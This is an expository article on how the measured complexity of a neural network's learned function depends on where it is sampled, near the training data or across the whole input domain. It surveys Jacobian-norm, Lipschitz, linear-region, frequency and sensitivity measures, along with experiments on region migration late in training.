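# Measuring the complexity of a learned function near its data and over its whole input domain

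## Learned functions, input distributions and measures of complexity

The complexity of a function depends on the inputs over which one examines it. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* with two functions of one variable, x³ sin x and x. Over the whole number line, x³ sin x is the more complex because it oscillates in ever larger waves, while x is a straight line. Between −0.01 and 0.01, x is the more complex. On that interval x³ sin x behaves like x⁴ and never exceeds about 0.00000001, so it is almost the constant 0, while x has a slope of 1. The steepest slope of x³ sin x there is about 0.000004, whereas at x = 10 its slope has a magnitude of about 1,000. Ranking the two functions by steepness therefore gives one order near zero and the opposite order over a wide range.

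The functions that neural networks compute can also behave very differently near their training data than far from it.

### What training fixes and what it leaves open

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them step by step, usually by stochastic gradient descent (small corrections, each computed from a few examples), until the formula reproduces the answers in a training set. The learned function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the trained network computes. It is defined for every input the network can accept, and this set, the input domain, is far larger than the set of inputs that occur in practice. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) uses photograph classifiers that take 150,528 numbers as input and return 1,000 scores, one per category. The training set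 holds about 1.2 million photographs, but the network also returns 1,000 scores for any other list of 150,528 numbers. Nearly all such lists look like television static.

The inputs that actually occur are modeled as draws from a data distribution, a probability distribution over the input domain. Its support is the set of inputs that can occur. Training examples come from this distribution, and the examples in the test set, which are not used in training, usually do too. A network generalizes if it does well on the test set, and its generalization error is the share of test examples it gets wrong.

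*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies a toy system small enough that its possible inputs and functions can be counted. Each input has seven entries, each 0 or 1, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each input, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If training covers 64 of the inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, match every training example exactly and differ only on the other 64 inputs. These functions are called interpolators. An interpolator picked at random does no better than coin tosses on the remaining inputs. Trained networks often do much better, so something besides the examples must favour some interpolators over others. This is usually called inductive bias, and it can come from the design of the network, the training procedure, or both.

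If the 64 training inputs are a random half of the table, the missing inputs resemble them. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, instead exclude a whole part of the input domain, the unseen domain, from training. In their simplest case, the inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and the first entry, x₁, is always +1 during training. If a function f fits the training examples, so does f(x) + (1 − x₁)Δ(x) for any function Δ, because the added term is zero when x₁ = 1. For example, f(x) = x₂ and Δ(x) = −x₂ give x₁x₂. No amount of such training data can distinguish x₂ from x₁x₂, yet they have opposite values throughout the unseen domain, where x₁ = −1.

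Generalization involves two distributions, one for training and one for testing. In the definition that Abbe and colleagues use, the training examples come from a distribution μ₁ and the test input from a distribution μ₂, and the algorithm generalizes to within ε if its expected loss (the average penalty for wrong outputs) on the test input is at most ε. This is ordinary generalization to new data from the same source when μ₁ and μ₂ are the same, but when they differ, some test inputs may be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning very unlikely or impossible under the training distribution. Inputs from an unseen domain are the extreme case. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) discusses a milder case, in which a classifier sorts photographs into water birds and land birds. If nearly all the water birds in training have water behind them, the training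 distribution seldom or never produces a water bird on land.

Much work on images also assumes that the support lies on or near a surface of lower dimension inside the input domain, called the data manifold. A photograph has 150,528 coordinates, but neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so describing how one photograph differs from another may take far fewer numbers. Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2021), in *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks*, base their measure of complexity on this assumption and disregard what the function does elsewhere. Whether that is reasonable depends on the task. Abbe and colleagues doubt that it is for arithmetic and logic, where most combinations of symbols could be a valid question and the possible inputs need not cluster on a lower-dimensional surface that the training data sample well.

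### Measures of complexity

Classical learning theory measures the complexity of a hypothesis class, the set of all functions a network could compute under any setting of its parameters. The best-known measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It is the same for a network that has learned a straight line and one of the same design that has memorised random labels. Distinguishing them requires measuring the individual learned functions.

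One way to measure a function's complexity is to ask how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the input. The Jacobian of a network at an input x is the table of derivatives Jᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, the rate at which output i changes as input coordinate j changes. The Jacobian norm is the size of this table, usually ‖J(x)‖ = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²). Novak and colleagues note that if Gaussian noise of small variance ε is added to every coordinate of x, the expected squared change in the output is about ε‖J(x)‖². The norm describes the function at a single point, so a score for the whole function needs an average over some collection of inputs. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, average the squared norm over a dataset and call the result geometric complexity.

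The Lipschitz constant replaces the average by the worst case. It is the smallest number C such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ C‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y in the domain. For a differentiable function on a convex domain it equals the largest Jacobian norm found anywhere in the domain, where the norm is now the greatest stretch in any one direction. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, which rules out an efficient general method unless a widely held conjecture fails, and so Khromov and Singh work with bounds. The largest Jacobian norm on the training set, for instance, can never exceed the true constant but may fall short of it. Dherin and colleagues point out that a network can have low geometric complexity and a high Lipschitz constant at once, because the function may be rough in places where there are no training data.

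Another approach is to count the linear pieces of the function computed by a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common component that passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A ReLU network computes a continuous function whose input domain divides into finitely many linear regions, and on each region the function is affine, of the form Ax + b. A function with more regions can have more bends. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) identify six commonly used definitions of a linear region that can give different counts. Some depend on which neurons are active, others on the function alone. One of their examples, a network with six hidden neurons that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on the definition. Exact counting is intractable (#P-hard)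 under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer. It takes less computation to count the boundaries between regions along a path or in a small neighbourhood of one input. The density of boundaries in such a neighbourhood is called the local complexity.

Inside a linear region the slope does not change, so the Lipschitz constant of the region is just the size of the gradient at any point in it, a fact on which *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) builds its own measure. For a ReLU network the formula of Dherin and colleagues therefore becomes a sum over regions,

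Σ (nᵢ/|D|) ‖Aᵢ‖²,

where nᵢ is the number of data points in region i, |D| is the number of data points in all, and Aᵢ is the matrix of slopes there. A region without data adds nothing to this sum, however steep it is. In a plain count of regions it adds one, like any other. Szymanski and colleagues describe the limiting case: if every valid input keeps all the neurons in their linear range, the network is effectively as simple as a linear model, whatever its size and however many bends it has elsewhere.

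Frequency offers yet another scale. One can approximate a function on a bounded domain by a sum of sine waves, and Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, score a function by its average frequency,

Σ k·f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k),

where f̃(k) is the weight of the wave with frequency k. Slow undulations score low and fine ripples score high. Polynomials of rising order can take the place of the waves, with the average order as the score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, use nearly the same average under the name of effective degree. The formulas all but coincide, and the inputs are quite different: Teney and colleagues evaluate the network on a regular grid over the cube from −1 to 1 in every coordinate, Zhang and colleagues along straight paths between pairs of data points.

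The frequency of a function also depends on whether one measures it along the data manifold or over the surrounding input domain. According to *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), a function that oscillates fast along a complicated manifold can have a lower frequency in the input domain. For example, if a road zigzags across a straight border, a function that indicates the country changes value many times along the road but only once across the map.

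For strings of +1s and −1s, products of entries do the work of the sine waves. The majority vote of three, an example from Abbe and colleagues, is

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The function's degree is 3, the number of factors in its longest product. Its degree profile lists the sum of the squared coefficients for products of each length, here ¾ for single entries, 0 for pairs and ¼ for the triple. To compare two functions, one starts with the longest products, and the function with the smaller sum there is simpler. Each coefficient is an average over all possible inputs, including unseen ones, so x₁x₂ has degree 2 and x₂ has degree 1 even when the two agree on every training example.

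The last measure asks how briefly one can describe the function. The ideal version is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string, which no algorithm can compute in general. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use a compression method as a stand-in. They take the system with seven binary entries, write its 128 answers in a row as a string of zeros and ones, and let a Lempel–Ziv compressor split the string into a dictionary of "words". The score is

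K = log₂(n) · [N(forwards) + N(backwards)] / 2,

where n is the length of the string and N is the number of words when the compressor reads it in the given direction. A constant function receives log₂(128) = 7 by definition. The string 010101… contains as many ones as zeros, as a random string roughly does, but it repeats and so scores low. One oddity is that the string depends on the order in which one lists the inputs, which is no property of the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues list them in numerical order and consider the effect negligible for orderings as simple as that. Size is the greater obstacle, because nobody could write out the full table for a photograph classifier.

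### Simplicity bias

These measures often increase together, but they can disagree even on a fixed set of inputs. The function 1000x is a straight line with a slope of 1,000, while 0.001 sin(1000x) never has a slope above 1 but oscillates about 160 times per unit of x. The line is therefore more complex by the Jacobian norm but less complex by frequency. Valle Pérez and colleagues left open which measure best captures the regularity of real-world data, and eight years later Zhang and colleagues still describe a broadly applicable measure as elusive.

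The disagreement matters because simplicity has become a popular explanation of why networks generalize. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit their data with simple functions when more complex ones would fit as well. Researchers differ on where it arises. Marty and colleagues describe it as a tendency of learning algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent, whereas *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes a preference that exists even before training. Valle Pérez and colleagues also place it before training. They argue that far more parameter settings produce any given simple function than any given complex one, so we should expect to find a simple function. This bias helps if the true rule behind the data is also simple, but it can also hurt. In the bird photographs, the background is an easier clue than the bird's anatomy,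 and a network that relies on the background will fail when it changes.

A claim of simplicity bias is incomplete until it names a measure and a sampling region, the set or distribution of inputs at which one evaluates the measure. A network could be affine across all the photographs in the data distribution and jagged everywhere else. Its on-data complexity, measured at inputs from the data distribution, would be very low, but its whole-domain complexity, measured for example on uniform samples from the entire input domain, would be very high. The choice of region may also change which of two networks is simpler, as with x³ sin x and x. This leaves open which region one should use to predict a network's accuracy on new data from the same source, and which to predict its behavior on inputs of a different kind.

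## Where a complexity measure looks

Several of the measures above share one form. One picks a local quantity c(f, x), which describes the function f around a single input x, and averages it over inputs from a distribution μ:

C(f, μ) = E_{x∼μ}[c(f, x)].

In geometric complexity, c is the squared Jacobian norm and μ weights every example in a dataset equally. Novak and colleagues average the unsquared Jacobian norm over test images. A worst-case measure, such as the Lipschitz constant, replaces the average with a supremum over a set S of inputs, sup_{x∈S} c(f, x), which is roughly the largest value c takes in S.

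Enlarging the region can raise or lower an average, but it can't lower a supremum. The supremum also doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so it is the same for any two distributions with the same support.

### Two functions that change rank

Let c be the squared slope of a function of one variable whose domain is [−10, 10] and whose data lie in [−1, 1]. Function A has slope 1 on the data and zigzags with slopes of 5 and −5 outside. Function B zigzags with slopes of 3 and −3 on the data and is constant outside.

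| | Mean squared slope on the data | Mean squared slope over the domain | Steepest slope on the data | Steepest slope over the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 22.6 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |

The data occupy 2 of the 20 units of the domain, so uniform sampling gives A a score of (2 × 1 + 18 × 25)/20 = 22.6 and B a score of (2 × 9 + 18 × 0)/20 = 0.9. B is therefore simpler by a factor of about 25 over the domain, although A is simpler by a factor of nine on the data. Comparing their steepest slopes also makes A simpler on the data and B simpler over the domain. Both functions can fit the same training examples exactly, because B can zigzag around the straight line that A follows, crossing it at each example.

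Whether A or B is simpler depends on the share p of inputs that come from outside [−1, 1], the range of the data. A scores 1 + 24p and B scores 9(1 − p). The two scores are equal at p = 8/33, so A is simpler until about 24% of the inputs lie outside that range.

### Six sampling regions

Researchers have evaluated complexity in roughly six kinds of region. The narrowest is the training set. A function can be flat around every training example, at the height of that example's label, and steep in between. Its slope at the training examples is then 0 even if the labels are random, so measuring slope only there cannot distinguish a sensible rule from memorised noise. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* faces the same difficulty. Its analysis first covers only linear regions that contain a training point, and it needs further conditions on the training process to cover regions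 that contain none.

Fresh data from the same distribution will sometimes land on the ramps, and the more often they do, the higher the score. These inputs need no labels, since the Jacobian does not depend on the correct answer. However, a test set can miss steep regions that contain few inputs. If a steep region contains one input in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 images misses it with a probability of about 90%. If the squared slope there is 1,000,000, the region adds 10 to the true average and usually nothing to the measured one.

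A third option is to examine a small neighbourhood of each data point, which can reveal a cliff just beside the data. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, do this for the boundaries between linear regions. They take a ball around x, divide the area of the boundaries inside it by the volume of the ball, and let the radius shrink to zero. For a fixed network the result would nearly always be 0, because almost no input lies exactly on a boundary and a small enough ball around any other input misses them all. So they add Gaussian noise to the biases (the constants that set each neuron's threshold), which shifts the boundaries about, and take the expected density. The average over the data distribution is their local complexity, approximately

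Σᵢ E[‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) 1ᵢ(x)].

Here zᵢ(x) is the signal that neuron i compares with its threshold, ρᵢ is the probability density of the noisy threshold, and 1ᵢ(x) is 1 if the neuron can affect the output at x and 0 otherwise. If a network has one input and one neuron, which switches on where wx exceeds β, the neuron's boundary is the point β/w. Noise of standard deviation σ in the threshold spreads that point into a bell curve of standard deviation σ/|w|, and the local quantity at x is the height of the curve there. A boundary many of these standard deviations away from all the data adds almost nothing to the local quantity at the data points.

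Measuring along paths between data points covers more of the input domain. Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 ImageNet photographs at which a trained classifier had the largest Jacobian norms and measured the norm at a million weighted averages of them. The norms were larger than on the ordinary training images, but by less than a factor of two. Different paths can join the same two data points. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (Tiwari and Konidaris, 2022) connects two portraits in two ways. One path is a straight line through pixel space, and its midpoint shows the two faces superimposed. The other is a curve made from 100 pictures produced by an image generator, each of which looks like a face. Novak and colleagues similarly use paths made by shifting a digit sideways, which stay close to real digits, and ellipses through three training images, which leave the data and return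 to it. Counting the boundaries along a path shows how the function bends along that path, but not in other directions.

The fifth region is a box, sampled uniformly. This sampling shows how the function behaves at a typical point of the domain, but it may show nothing about how it behaves on the data. Tiwari and Konidaris raise this objection to an earlier theory of linear regions, which assumed that inputs are spread evenly over the unit cube. A data manifold of lower dimension than the cube has zero volume in it, so a uniform sample lands on the manifold with probability zero.

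Finally, a measure can cover all inputs when there are finitely many. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) does this for functions of seven bits, using the same compression score as Valle Pérez and colleagues. This score is not an average of a local quantity, but it still depends on which inputs are included. For example, the function with outputs 0101… copies the last bit of the input, so it is constant on the inputs that end in 0.

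Real-valued inputs are harder, because no uniform distribution exists on an unbounded domain. A supremum can still be defined there, and multiplying together the largest stretch of each layer gives an upper bound on it. Khromov and Singh compare this bound with direct measurements on a toy problem, three overlapping classes of points in the square [−5, 5]². The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 at a million points spread over the square, while the layer-by-layer bound was 389.1. The two measured maxima are close because the function is steepest at the borders between classes, and the classes overlap so much that training points lie right beside the borders. A million points also cover a square far better than they could cover the space of photographs. For ResNet50, a large photograph classifier, the bound exceeded the largest norm on the sampled training images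 by about 40 orders of magnitude, so almost any behavior away from the data is consistent with both figures.

### Directions along the data and away from them

The choice of μ determines where we evaluate c, but c may still depend on inputs that never occur. Suppose the data lie on the line x₂ = 0 in a plane, and f = x₁ + 100x₂. Along the data, f changes at a rate of 1. The gradient at those points is (1, 100), which has length √10,001, or about 100. The average Jacobian norm over the data is therefore about 100, nearly all of it due to x₂, which never varies in the data.

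The choice between measuring slope along the data and using the full gradient can also reverse a ranking. The function g = 10x₁ has a slope of 10 by both measures. The function f is simpler than g along the data but more complex by the full gradient, even though both comparisons use the same inputs.

On a curved data manifold, the tangent space at x takes the place of the line. It consists of the directions in which one can move from x and, for a very small step, remain on the manifold. If P is the projection onto the tangent space, the squared gradient splits into two parts,

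‖∇f‖² = ‖P∇f‖² + ‖(I − P)∇f‖²,

which are 1 and 10,000 in the example. Tiwari and Konidaris make this projection for every neuron when they count region boundaries on a manifold. Patel and Montúfar's formula, by contrast, contains the full gradient of each neuron.

The data on the line x₂ = 0 do not constrain the function off the line, since x₁ + kx₂ gives the same answers on them for every k. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) encounters this problem when it trains several models on the same examples and requires their gradients to be at right angles so that the models differ. The functions x₁ + 100x₂ and x₁ − 0.01x₂ meet the requirement, because 1 × 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0, yet they agree on every data point. The paper therefore estimates the manifold the data lie on from unlabelled examples and penalises any gradient that points away from it.

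Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, measured the size of the off-data part in real networks, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They estimated the tangent space at each photograph with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and rebuilds it. Then they added random noise of a fixed size, either along the tangent space or perpendicular to it, and recorded how much a classifier's output changed. Classifiers that had little or no training against noise reacted more to the perpendicular noise.

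Stronger training against noise steadily reduced the network's response to noise perpendicular to the manifold. Its response to noise along the manifold stayed about the same until the strongest settings, where it fell and accuracy fell steeply too. Srinivas and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which the network must vary along the manifold to tell the categories apart, but nothing in the data stops it from becoming flat in the other directions. If their estimate of the tangent space is sound, the full Jacobian norm at data points can fall substantially while the function varies just as much from one real photograph to another.

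Random noise is a poor way to measure how a function varies along the data. If the data vary in k out of d directions, only k/d of a random perturbation's squared length lies in those k directions, on average. Tiwari and Konidaris illustrate a manifold with face paintings that have about 3.2 million coordinates but might vary in only 10 ways. For these paintings, the share would be about three millionths.

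The distinction also applies to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them. According to *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), ordinary adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. One can also search for them on the manifold, and the paper equates robustness to those with what is essentially generalization. That seems right, since an adversarial example on the manifold is another valid input that the network gets wrong.

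### Rare inputs

The support of a normal distribution is the whole number line, so for normally distributed data, a supremum over the support is already a whole-domain measure. An average over the same distribution can give a very different result. Suppose a function has slope 1 within six standard deviations of the mean and slope 1,000 beyond. About two inputs in a billion lie that far out, so the mean squared slope is 1.002, while the supremum of the slope is 1,000. The average better describes how the function behaves on ordinary data.

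Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2020), in *Functions with average smoothness*, build a theory of learning on this difference. Learning a function of d variables with Lipschitz constant L takes on the order of L^d examples, and a single pair of inputs can make L as large as one likes. They replace L by an average over μ of the slope

Λ(x) = sup_{x′} |f(x) − f(x′)| / distance(x, x′).

Only x comes from μ, though. The second input x′ ranges over the whole space, so the score can depend on the function's values where there is no data. Suppose the first tooth of function A rises from 1 at x = 1 to 6 at x = 2. Then Λ(0) is at least 6/2 = 3, even though A has slope 1 throughout the data.

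The average can also be infinite. For a step from 0 to 1 at x = ½, Λ(x) = 1/|x − ½|. If the data are uniform on [0, 1], the mean of Λ is infinite because some inputs fall arbitrarily close to the step. If the data are uniform on [0, ¼] ∪ [¾, 1], the mean for the same function is 4 ln 2, or about 2.8. Ashlagi and colleagues handle the infinite case with a "weak mean", the supremum over t of t times the probability that Λ is at least t. For the step with data uniform on [0, 1], the weak mean is 2. *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness* (2023), which uses a more general notion of slope, likewise places one step function in two different smoothness classes by changing only the distribution.

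### Discrete inputs

Functions of bits have no derivatives, and the usual substitute is sensitivity, the number of single entries whose flip changes the output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes it as a discrete analogue of smoothness. The majority vote of three has an average sensitivity of 1.5 over all eight inputs. No single flip changes the outcome of the two unanimous votes, and two of the three possible flips change the outcome of each of the six split votes. The degree profile gives the same average, ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3. But if every vote in the data is unanimous, the average over the data is 0.

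Flipping a coordinate can also move an input out of the support. In the earlier example where x₁ is always +1 in training, the functions x₂ and x₁x₂ agree on every training input. Their sensitivities at those inputs are 1 and 2, because x₁x₂ also changes when x₁ is flipped, which moves the input out of the support. Both functions score 1 if we count only flips that stay within the support. This is the discrete version of the x₁ + 100x₂ example.

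Restricting flips to those that stay in the support can hide variation in the output. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, flipping either one alone leaves the support, so the function x₁ scores 0 even though its output varies across the data. Detecting this variation requires flipping both entries together, which block sensitivity allows. As *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2023) explains, block sensitivity counts separate groups of entries that can each be changed to change the output. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) applies it to text, where the entries are tokens (words or pieces of words). A text of n tokens has 2ⁿ possible groups, so the calculation uses at most 8n + 256 of them, mostly runs of adjacent tokens. For 20 tokens, that is at most 416 groups instead of about a million, and the result is only a lower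 bound.

### The size of the box and the choice of units

The whole-domain scores of A and B were computed on the box [−10, 10], but the functions themselves don't determine which box to use. On [−L, L], if the same patterns continue, A scores (1 + 25(L − 1))/L and B scores 9/L. A's score overtakes B's at L = 1.32, just outside the data, and at L = 100 the scores are about 24.8 and 0.09. The limits on pixel brightness suggest a natural box for images, but prices and distances have no such limits. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so as the box grows, the bounded regions' share of its volume shrinks to zero, and the average in the limit depends only on the regions that extend to infinity.

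The length of a gradient also depends on the units of the inputs. Measuring x₂ in units a hundred times smaller turns x₁ + 100x₂ into x₁ + x₂, and the length of the gradient falls from about 100 to about 1.4.

Training can also push a network to be simple, either near its data or over its whole input domain. *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber and colleagues, 2020) compares a method of each kind. A gradient penalty discourages steep slopes at inputs from a chosen distribution, which may be the data, their surroundings or, for generative models, lines between real and generated samples. Spectral normalization limits the stretch of every layer to 1, which limits the slope over the whole domain. On a toy problem of separating two interlocking crescents of points, the network with the gradient penalty did well, and the one with spectral normalization did much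 worse.

Rosca and colleagues take this as evidence that forcing a function to be smooth where there are no data wastes its capacity. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of where smoothness is imposed, because spectral normalization also restricts each layer separately. The fit also improved greatly when they raised the limit from 1 to 10 or rescaled the data instead, so at least part of the poor fit came from a limit too tight for the scale of the data.

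## Experiments on one network near and away from its data

Functions A and B are invented examples. A is gentle on its data and jagged elsewhere, and B is the reverse. Finding out whether real networks resemble either one requires measuring the same trained network in several regions.

### Three ellipses

In 2018, Novak and colleagues measured the complexity of a network's learned function near and away from its data. The network classified MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and had 20 layers, each 200 neurons wide. They trained it 128 times and averaged the results.

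Each input is a list of 784 pixel values, and the experiments varied the input along three kinds of ellipse in this space. The first was a random ellipse around the origin. Its points are about as far from the origin as the training images are, roughly 28 units, but a typical point on it is about 40 units from any given training image and looks like static. The second passed through three training images of different digits, and the third through three images of the same digit. Between the images, the second and third ellipses pass through mixtures of them. A mixture of three 2s still looks somewhat like a 2, while a mixture of a 2, a 5 and a 9 doesn't look like any handwritten digit.

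Matching the distance from the origin mattered because the network had no biases. All the boundaries between its linear regions therefore extended outwards from the origin and spread apart with distance, like the spokes of a wheel. An ellipse farther out would have crossed fewer boundaries per unit of length for that reason alone.

Novak and colleagues computed the Jacobian norm at about a million points along each curve and counted transitions, which are neurons switching on or off between one point and the next. Both measures dropped sharply near each training image and rose again in between. They rose higher between images of different digits than between images of the same digit. On the random ellipses, both measures stayed roughly level. The researchers also mapped the boundaries of another MNIST network on a flat slice through three training images. After training, the boundaries of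 its last hidden layer were very unevenly spread, with few near the three images.

The Jacobian norm may drop near the training images only because the network is more certain about its answers there. Novak and colleagues differentiate the probabilities that the network assigns to the digits, which it computes from raw scores. With two classes, the slope of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the two raw scores. That factor is 0.25 where the network is undecided, at p = 0.5, and about 0.001 where it is nearly certain, at p = 0.999. Trained networks are usually nearly certain about their training images, so the probabilities could be 250 times flatter there even if the raw scores were equally steep everywhere. The number of transitions doesn't depend on the probabilities, so its drop near the training images is better evidence that the network is simpler there.

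The difference between the two ellipses through training images also has two possible explanations. Novak and colleagues attribute the higher peaks between different digits to distance from the data, since a mixture of a 2 and a 5 is a less plausible image than a mixture of two 2s. But a network that classifies both digits correctly must change its answer somewhere between a 2 and a 5, which it doesn't have to do between two 2s. The higher peaks may therefore reflect closeness to a decision boundary, the border between inputs the network assigns to different classes.

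Tiwari and Konidaris's comparison of two routes between portraits avoids this problem because both routes join the same two pictures, so the network's output has to make the same overall change on each. They trained a network with two hidden layers, of 256 and 64 neurons, on paintings of faces reduced to 128 by 128 pixels and labelled 0 or 1 at random. There was therefore no sensible rule to learn, and fitting the labels required the output to vary from face to face. The density of region boundaries was lower along the curve of generated faces than along the straight line through superimposed ones, and this also held for three other choices of learning rate, momentum and batch size. The curve is longer, however, so it does not necessarily cross fewer boundaries in total.

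In the same paper, a network with only 26 neurons learned a wave along a circle and along another curve, a tractrix, of about the same length. Throughout training, it divided each curve into close to 26 pieces, with more on the tractrix than on the circle. The number of pieces also stayed proportional to the number of neurons when the circle was placed in spaces of higher dimension. The number of regions the data fall into thus depends on the shape of the data manifold, and here it hardly depended on the dimension of the surrounding space.

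### Three phases of training

These measurements mostly describe networks that have finished training. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) tracks the density of boundaries throughout training. It measures this density around training examples, test examples and points drawn uniformly at random from the range of the data.

The local complexity at a point is estimated from 50 points around it, found by stepping 0.005 forwards and backwards along each of 25 random directions at right angles to one another. These points are the corners of a small neighbourhood. Each neuron in the first layer switches at a flat surface. If that surface cuts through the neighbourhood, the neuron's input is positive at some corners and negative at others. The neurons for which this happens are counted, then the corners are passed through the layer and the count is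 repeated in the next one. The score is the total over all layers.

The method is only approximate in the deeper layers because the earlier layers distort the neighbourhood. In the convolutional network that Humayun and colleagues examined, this distortion stayed small for steps of up to 0.014. They also compared the estimates with exact counts of linear regions around 500 training images, 20 times during the training of a small network, and the estimates and counts rose and fell together. Most experiments used 1,024 points of each kind, but those on MNIST used 1,000 training images, 10,000 test images and 10,000 random points.

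Local complexity around the data usually fell, rose until the network fitted its training examples, then fell again. The first fall is the least dependable part of this pattern and disappears if the network starts with unusually large weights. In a four-layer MNIST network with 1,000 training images, the final fall began after about 10,000 of the 100,000 training steps, around the time the network began to classify adversarial examples correctly. Humayun and colleagues regard this as a form of grokking, in which a network improves markedly on new inputs long after it has fitted its training examples.

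In the fully connected MNIST networks, the boundaries first concentrated around individual training images, so complexity was higher there than around test images. During the final fall in complexity, it became lower around training images than around test images. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the complexity curves for training and test images were almost indistinguishable, so the change affected the whole data distribution, not just the training examples.

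When Humayun and colleagues gave the MNIST images random labels, the middle phase lasted longer, and its length increased with the number of images the network had to memorise. This delay appeared at both training and test images but was much weaker at the random points. It would therefore have been hard to tell how much the network was memorising from random points across the whole domain alone.

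### Where the boundaries went

In the final phase, complexity on MNIST also fell at the random points, a result Humayun and colleagues call perplexing. The average density of boundaries in a box is their total area inside it divided by the box's volume, so moving them around inside the box does not change the average. The random points should therefore not have shown a fall if the boundaries had only moved away from the data and spread over the rest of the domain. Either the box contained less boundary area, because some boundaries had shrunk or left it, or the boundaries had gathered in a part of the box so small that 10,000 random points hardly ever landed there.

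None of the three sets of points therefore included the region the boundaries had moved to. Someone who looked only at these points would have concluded that the network was becoming simpler everywhere.

Humayun and colleagues found the boundaries between linear regions with SplineCam, a program that uses a network's weights to calculate exactly where each neuron switches within a chosen two-dimensional slice of the input domain. They took slices through three training images. Late in training, the boundaries had crowded together along the decision boundary and left large linear regions around the images. Humayun and colleagues call this change "region migration". In one network, they counted the linear regions in four squares of equal area. Two squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and two farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018, so the density was about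 three times as high near the decision boundary. The slope of the function was also greatest there.

That network started with weights eight times the usual size, which is a known way to induce grokking. But the slices through a network with ordinary starting weights show the same crowding, so large starting weights aren't needed to produce it.

The slices do not account for the whole fall at the random points. A plane through three training images of different classes must cross a decision boundary, and it is a tiny, unrepresentative part of a 784-dimensional space. On that plane, the boundaries clearly became denser near the decision boundary. Working out how much of the missing area moved there and how much disappeared would require an estimate of the total area, which slices of this kind cannot provide.

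Region migration favours one explanation of the ellipse results, which is that Novak and colleagues found high peaks between different digits because the network has to change its prediction there. It also adds the neighbourhood of the decision boundary to the usual sampling regions. Unlike the training set or a box, this neighbourhood can't be specified in advance, because it depends on what the network has learned.

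### Networks with batch normalization

Nearly all these experiments left out batch normalization, a component that was standard in high-performing image classifiers. It rescales each neuron's input using the mean and standard deviation over the current batch of examples. Leaving aside a shift that the network can learn, a neuron with weights w then switches where

⟨w, v⟩ = μ,

where v is the input to the layer and μ is the mean of ⟨w, v⟩ over the batch. The distance from v to this surface is |⟨w, v⟩ − μ| / ‖w‖. The mean of a set of numbers is the value with the smallest average squared distance to them, so no other choice of μ would bring the surface closer to the batch by this standard. Batch normalization thus keeps moving the boundaries back towards the data.

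When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalization to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, local complexity was higher and did not fall at first. More boundaries also remained around the data after the final fall, and the network did not become robust to adversarial examples. In a ResNet18, a mid-sized image classifier, trained with batch normalization on the full ImageNet dataset, complexity around test images kept rising for as long as they measured it.

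The drop in complexity around the data late in training is therefore not a general property of trained networks. It depends on whether the network uses batch normalization, a design choice that has little to do with the data or the task. Training for a long time does not by itself guarantee region migration. Networks with batch normalization may still be less complex around their data than elsewhere, but testing this would require comparing the two areas at the same point in training.

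### Boundaries, slopes and bends

Patel and Montúfar took up the late fall in 2025 and tried to explain what it implies about the function. They reproduced it on 1,000 MNIST images with a network of four layers of 200 neurons, and found some evidence of it on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. They also proved a bound that links the density of boundaries near the data to the average slope there. Without some correction terms, which are often small, it has the form

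average slope ≤ (C / cL) × local complexity.

L is the number of layers, c is a constant that depends on the noise in the definition of local complexity, and C is the largest Lipschitz constant of any part of the network that runs from a hidden layer to the output.

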